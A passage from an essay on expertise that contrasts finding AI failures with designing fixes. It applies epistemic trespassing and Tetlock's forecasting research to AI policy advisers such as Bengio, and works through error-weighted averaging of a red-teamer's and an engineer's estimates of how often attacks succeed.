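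A record of finding failures gives the least support to the claim "My fix will work." That claim covers every attack, including ones nobody has invented, as well as users, costs and side effects. In the New York class, many of the good attackers had written poor defences.

### Experts who warn and recommend

The same distinction applies to scientists who warn the public about AI and recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed an open letter in 2023 that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. His expertise bears directly on the claim that such systems might become dangerous, which is a version of "this fails". The claim that existing safeguards won't prevent the danger is a version of "your fix will fail", and it depends partly on how companies behave. Whether a pause would reduce the danger depends on who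 would comply, how governments would check and what the laboratories would do afterwards. Skill in machine learning helps much less with those questions.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) calls experts trespassers when they pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. He defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Studies found no such benefit. Ballantyne chose cases like this because they went wrong, so they don't show how often experts make mistakes outside their fields.

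His idea of a hybridised question is more useful for AI policy. Answering such a question takes evidence or skills from several fields, so an expert in any one of them is partly an outsider. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which takes knowledge of engineering, climate and more. Whether to pause AI training is also a hybridised question, so a specialist in regulation who has never studied how models fail would be trespassing too.

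Some evidence suggests that the gap exists in AI. The people MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs don't know which government agencies exist, what regulators can do or how policy gets made. They also said that much of this knowledge comes only from working in government. However, MATS held fewer interviews about policy than about technical work.

Deferring to technical experts may still be better than the alternatives, because someone who understands a failure can at least rule out policies that wouldn't address it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions about world events. Collins stresses in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the resulting book, that the experts forecast badly but other people did worse, and that simple statistical rules beat both. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in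 *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, but not very good at forecasting.

That looks like being better at finding problems than at fixing them. Foreseeing how AI might go wrong takes imagination, while claiming that a law will prevent it means making a forecast. Tetlock's experts were predicting politics, and a computer scientist predicting the effects of a law has no obvious reason to do better. It would therefore be reasonable to treat the scientist's warning as expert evidence and the recommended policy as a serious option to compare with others.

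How the scientist treats other experts also matters. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that people can be justified in judging matters outside their field more often than most philosophers think, provided they know how and to whom to defer. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, describe research in which the people most dismissive of scientists mostly lacked basic knowledge of scientific method. An adviser who has worked with lawyers and officials and can explain their objections deserves more weight than one who dismisses them. Bengio has since chaired the International AI Safety Report, which draws on experts from many countries, so his views on policy probably deserve more weight now than in 2023.

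### Weighting two advisers by their errors

When two advisers disagree about a number, their past errors show how much weight each deserves. Suppose a company wants to know how often attacks will succeed after a proposed fix. A red-teamer says 40% and an engineer who has built many defences says 10%. On past questions of this kind, the red-teamer was typically wrong by 20 percentage points and the engineer by 10.

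If their errors are independent and neither consistently guesses too high or too low, the best weights are proportional to 1 divided by the square of each adviser's typical error. This gives 1/400 for the red-teamer and 1/100 for the engineer, so the weights are 20% and 80%. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16%. Its typical error is about 8.9 points, slightly less than the engineer's 10, so the red-teamer's estimate is still worth including.

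The weights should change with the question. Suppose the company also asks how often attacks succeed against the current, unprotected system. On this question, the red-teamer's typical error is 5 points and the engineer's is 15, so the red-teamer gets 90% of the weight. If the red-teamer says 60% and the engineer says 30%, the combined estimate is 57%.

Combining advice helps less when the advisers make the same mistakes. In the first example, if the two advisers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the red-teamer would fall from 20% to zero. This is a reason to prefer a second adviser with a different background, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

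A consistent bias is easier to correct. If the red-teamer's 20-point error came partly from estimates that averaged 15 points too high, the company could subtract 15 and use 25% instead of 40%. The remaining error would be about 13 points, and the red-teamer's weight would rise to 36%. A finder who is consistently too pessimistic can therefore be a useful adviser, as long as someone has kept a record of the predictions.

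Few companies will have long records of their advisers' predictions. With only ten past predictions, an adviser whose measured typical error is 20 points could have a true typical error of anywhere from about 14 to 35, and one measured at 10 points could have a true error of about 7 to 18. Because these estimates are so uncertain, the weights should be closer to equal than the formula suggests. If the advisers still disagree widely and the fix is easy to test, the company will learn more by spending a week attacking the fix than by adjusting the weights.
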